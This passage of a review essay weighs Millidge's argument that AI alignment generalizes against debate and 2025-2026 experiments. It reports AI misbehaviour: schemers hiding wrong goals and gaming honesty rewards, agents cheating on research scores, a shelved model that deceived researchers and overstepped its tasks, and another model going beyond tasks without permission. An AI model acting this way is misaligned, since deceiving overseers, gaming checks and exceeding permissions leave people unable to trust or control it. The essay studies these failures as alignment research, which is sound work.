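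Another commenter suggested a way to make an AI care about the human values it understands. Human innate drives respond to simple signals such as sweetness, because DNA has limited room for anything more complicated. Sweetness stopped being a reliable guide to what is good for people once they invented foods like ice cream. A goal based on a learned concept, such as human flourishing, should carry over better, because what makes a concept useful is that it applies in varied situations. One proposal is to get a trained AI to think about human flourishing, and then set the part of it that evaluates plans to value that concept as highly as possible. If this worked, it would supply the step that Millidge's argument needs. But the commenter thought it wildly unlikely that an AI would form good goals without deliberate effort. Even with that effort, an agent might have to reconcile its trained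 habits with its stated goals, much as a teenager does.

Noosphere89 argues that developers can reward an AI much more often than evolution rewarded humans, which should leave less room for it to learn to seek power as a means to other ends. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied that the industry is moving away from such dense feedback, and gave the example of a model rewarded only when it completes a formal proof. Nobody has to grade the habits the model picks up along the way, so Demski's reply weakens the case for relying on data alone.

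### Scheming is a different failure

In a separate exchange, a defender of Millidge's argument told Byrnes that developers who controlled all of an AI's training data could largely determine its values. The defender suggested that even a sociopath would develop quite different values if someone controlled everything they learned from. The defender's plan was to train the AI's rewards on labeled examples, including synthetic ones in which an AI behaves well while people behave badly, and to use other scenarios to get misaligned AIs to reveal themselves.

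Byrnes objected that such a reward depends on what an AI does, not why. If confessing to a plot earns a reward, the AI may learn to confess when there is no plot. If the confession needs proof, the AI may misbehave a little to have something to confess, and keep other misbehavior secret. To reward honest reports about the AI's intentions, developers would have to compare the reports with the intentions, which they don't know how to read.

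He therefore treats scheming as a different problem from poor generalization, where an AI goes wrong in a new situation. A scheming AI already has the wrong goals in the test environment and hides them there. This problem would remain even if Millidge were entirely right about how well an AI's judgment carries over to new situations, and a schemer that understood human values very well would be better at passing the tests.

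### Correcting mistakes of skill and mistakes of value

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written in 2026 at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argues for the opposite of Millidge's thesis without naming him. Its starting point is that developers never know exactly what their training rewards, because labels contain errors, programs have bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered.

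Capabilities can improve despite many flaws in training, because being smarter lowers almost any training loss. If a team accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model would learn less about the weather but would still know more than before. Even learning to cheat the grader can make a model more capable.

Alignment leaves less room for error than capabilities do. An AI with human-like empathy, trained on ten million calculus problems, might spend part of its time wondering whether this was the best thing to be doing. An AI with a stranger but more single-minded goal would score slightly better, so training would favor it. Graders may also reward agreeableness over sincerity, in which case training selects the wrong trait before the AI faces unfamiliar situations.

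The calculus example seems a little too strong. Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of comparing every possible one, so the network might keep its empathy and learn not to worry during calculus. The problem of graders who prefer agreeableness is harder to dismiss, because training could repeatedly reward the wrong trait.

The essay's second argument concerns how a capable AI responds when it notices its own mistakes. Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. If the model later uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm and the simulation works badly, it can trace the problem to its calculation and ignore that pattern next time. Its goal requires a working simulation, so it has a reason to correct itself even if no trainer is watching.

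Suppose flattery earned high ratings, and the AI came to value a mixture of seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It might notice this about itself, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants. It could reject the sycophancy, reject the niceness, or combine them into some new trait. No test comparable to a failed bridge simulation would show it which of these its trainers intended.

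This extends Yudkowsky's feedback argument from training to everything the AI does afterwards. The argument is strong on motives, but it partly supports Millidge's view of judgment. If an AI wrongly believes that people like a certain kind of flattery, it will make bad predictions about them, and it can correct the belief just as it corrected the logarithm. Its understanding of human values could therefore become very reliable while its goals stayed slightly wrong.

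One possible solution is for the AI to want the values its trainers meant it to have. It would then treat its desire to make people dependent as a mistake and use its abilities to fix it. The essay responds that developers would first have to instill this want cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's other desires. That is still a big requirement, but much smaller than instilling every human value separately. This approach also makes Millidge's point useful again, because such an AI would need a good understanding of what its trainers meant.

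A reply to an earlier version of the essay accepted that goals don't converge the way capabilities do. The respondent thought that language models probably already represent human values decently, but that current training tends to teach many special cases without connecting the model's behavior to that representation. Methods that learn from fewer examples might help, because people could check each example more carefully and catch those that teach the wrong lesson. Closer checking would help less with a problem raised in the earlier version, that a capable AI can score well on an alignment test by understanding what the testers want, whether or not it cares about it.

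## Experimental tests of the argument (2025–2026)

Millidge argued mostly from everyday examples. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on two claims his argument depends on: that judging is easier to learn than producing, and that good behavior learned in one setting carries over to others. None of them set out to test his essay, so their results bear on it only indirectly.

### Why training with a reward model works better

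In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues began by asking, like Dong and colleagues, why it helps to use a reward model, which adds no information to the human comparisons and may lose some.

They proved that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first has no advantage over training the policy directly. A policy gives every answer a probability, and the logarithm of that probability can serve as a score. If the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy, training either one on the comparisons produces the same scores. The next stage trains a policy to earn high rewards while keeping its answers varied. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward. If r is the logarithm of a policy's probabilities, e^r equals those probabilities, so this stage produces the same policy as direct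 training.

Using a reward model helped in practice. The team trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The methods with and without a reward model used the same starting model, human comparisons and loss. In a reward-model round, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, then trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the finished policies' summaries with human-written ones.

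| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% |
| One direct pass | 49.7% |
| Two direct passes | 52.2% |
| One reward-model round | 56.1% |
| One direct pass, then one reward-model round | 59.3% |

The fair comparisons, between policies with the same amount of training, are 56.1% against 49.7% and 59.3% against 52.2%. With 2.8 billion parameters, one round with the reward model gave 60.8% and one direct pass gave 54.9%.

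Swamy and colleagues found evidence against five explanations but couldn't rule out a sixth, that judging summaries is a simpler function than writing them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are big enough to learn complicated ones. On this explanation, the reward model learns a fairly simple standard, and training then has to search only among policies that are best by some simple standard.

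If judging is simpler than writing, a small reward model should be enough. In a test where a policy wrote several summaries and a reward model picked one, reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size. Making the reward model much larger than the policy didn't improve the picks.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as complicated as producing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this. The first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing them much simpler, and a reward-model round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second changed the standard to ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a hidden human summary appear, in order, in the model's. Judging accurately by that standard requires knowing the hidden summary, which would also be enough to write it. The reward-model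 round left the score about the same (0.352 against 0.354).

This is good evidence for Millidge's view of checking and producing, at least for summaries. But the advantage depends on the task. If human values are relatively simple to compute, as Millidge thinks, they should behave like ordinary summaries. If judging an unfamiliar situation well depends on thousands of particular facts about people, values could behave more like ROUGE-L.

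### Judging without being able to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. They compare two kinds of reward model that start from the same language model and use the same data. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, whose small added layer scores the language model's internal representation of an answer. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score comes from how much training has changed the probability of the answer:

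reward = β × ln(probability now / probability at the start)

where β is a fixed number. Any policy that trains directly on comparisons is also an implicit reward model. Explicit ones usually judge better, and one explanation, which Dong and colleagues had hinted at, is that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers as well as to recognize them.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ is 2.3 times β, that factor is about 10. A model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a correct answer could then learn to distinguish every correct answer from every wrong one and still have only a one-in-100-billion chance of producing a correct one.

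They then trained a billion-parameter model on the puzzle of the round trip through every town, using examples that each paired a valid trip with an invalid one. On new maps, the implicit model picked the valid trip 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When they asked the implicit model to find trips itself, it produced no correct ones, even for maps it had trained on.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the explicit model's usual advantage to the implicit model's reliance on surface wording. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular words, so raising the score of "the drug is safe" may not raise the score of "this medicine is harmless", and may even lower it. An explicit score depends on the model's internal representation, which tends to be similar for sentences that mean the same thing. In tests with six language models, explicit reward models were more accurate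 on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The two teams disagree about why a policy is a poor judge. Swamy and colleagues think it has to learn something as complicated as writing the answers. Razin and colleagues' puzzle result seems decisive against the idea that a policy must learn to write answers before it can judge them, because their policy judged very well without learning to write them. The result doesn't refute the findings that reward-model training makes better summarizers and that small reward models are enough for summaries, because Razin and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges, not the quality of the policies trained with them.

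The results are mixed for Millidge's first argument. One model judges 99.3% of trips correctly but finds none, which is a very clear case of judging without producing. If the explicit model's advantage comes from the underlying representation, Millidge is right that the language model already provides most of what judging requires. But then the scoring layer's small size doesn't show that judging is easy. The advantage also depends on a design choice and disappears when the subject changes. A change of subject is closer than a paraphrase to the kind of novelty that worried Soares.

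A study of factual knowledge also supports Millidge on robustness. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. The models could tell whether a stated fact was true before they could supply it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the old ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

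In the same study, after the team taught the models a new cure for the disease, the models gave the new cure when asked for one, but when checking answers they confirmed both the old and new cures as correct. The training had not included any indication that the old cure was now wrong. A model that judges values could have the same flaw and keep approving what people used to want.

### When there is no answer key

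*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Unlike questions about trips and invented facts, this question has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

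The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for chance. The team estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals and the team filtered out weak opinions. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no obvious advantage here, despite being among the best agents.

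A low score counts against the rule that judging is easy, but it doesn't show that a model has poor values, because choosing a proposal mostly means predicting which experiment will work.

Models do much better at this kind of research when they can measure their progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its scores on several tests and tried again. 28 experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. For each of the seven failures they addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours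 on average.

The comparison favored the agents. The people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, and each agent result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. But the agents' methods also worked on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

So models can produce good alignment methods but struggle to say which research proposals are good, which appears to reverse Millidge's rule. The agents didn't need good judgment about proposals, since they could try one and look at the score. Because checking was easy and accurate, producing good methods was easy too, as the "verifier's law" predicts. Some agents also cheated to raise their scores, which the team detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded from the results. In one common trick, an agent resubmitted an unchanged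 method in the hope of a luckier result.

### Reading about good conduct

Being a good judge is different from behaving well, so Millidge's argument also requires good behavior to generalize. In the online dispute of 2024, his defender suggested using synthetic text that shows good conduct early in models' training. OpenAI (2026) tried a version of this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*

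The team took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, after its initial training. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, such as invented news stories and film plots, about AIs that choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

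On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about aligned AIs highest. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both copies trained on documents about AI conduct did at least as well as the third, perhaps because either kind of document made the subject more prominent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the misaligned documents did better than the one trained on the aligned documents. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

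This result counts against the hope that a model will become good by reading about goodness. But the bad examples didn't generalize either, so it isn't evidence that misalignment generalizes better than alignment. The team tried only one kind of document, and notes that more text, or text introduced earlier, might work.

### Rewarding good conduct

Rewards worked much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier really exists. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded good answers. A comparison model got the same amount of training, all of it the usual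 kind.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain from training on such a distant subject, though the model still cheated a lot.

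The improvement seems to have depended on what was rewarded. When the team used the same conversations from the full set of subjects but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked. This fits the earlier result in which the models were given documents about good conduct but no reward for it.

The model's improvement doesn't seem to come only from refusing more often. It refused in 23.9% of answers on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, but where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognize tests. On 16 tests built from real user data, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so the larger figure may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

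The improvements also held up fairly well when the models were instructed to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

This is the best experimental support for Millidge's conclusion, because a small amount of rewarded good behavior changed conduct in very different settings. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues took up the idea because earlier studies had found that bad behavior spreads in the same way. Models that learned to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive people. So both good and bad traits can generalize well, and a lot depends on which traits the rewards actually teach. The experiment also didn't test the change that Soares expects to break alignment, because it moved the model to new subjects without making it far more capable.

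### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

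The case shows that a leading company can train a more capable model that still behaves unacceptably. It doesn't show a sharp left turn, because OpenAI found the problems in its own tests and could act on them. It also gives no direct evidence about the model's judgment, since a model that deceives researchers may know that they would object.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* describes a clearer example of that gap, from tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model often went beyond its task without the user's permission after receiving only automated messages. In 27% of cases, it stated that the messages were automated and went ahead anyway.

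### Agents after 2024

AI agents now handle long projects, which Millidge cited as a weakness, much better. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that by April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents kept improving large models for a week.

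Agents have also become good at unfamiliar tasks, which matters more for an argument about generalization. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of new games by playing them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

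Models' ability to judge what people want hasn't clearly kept up with their ability to solve hard problems. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as better than earlier ones at handling unclear instructions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

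This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most user feedback was negative too. If he is right about the grader, the cause may be over-optimization rather than poor judgment. One test would be to show the model its own finished work and the user's request, and ask whether the user would be happy.
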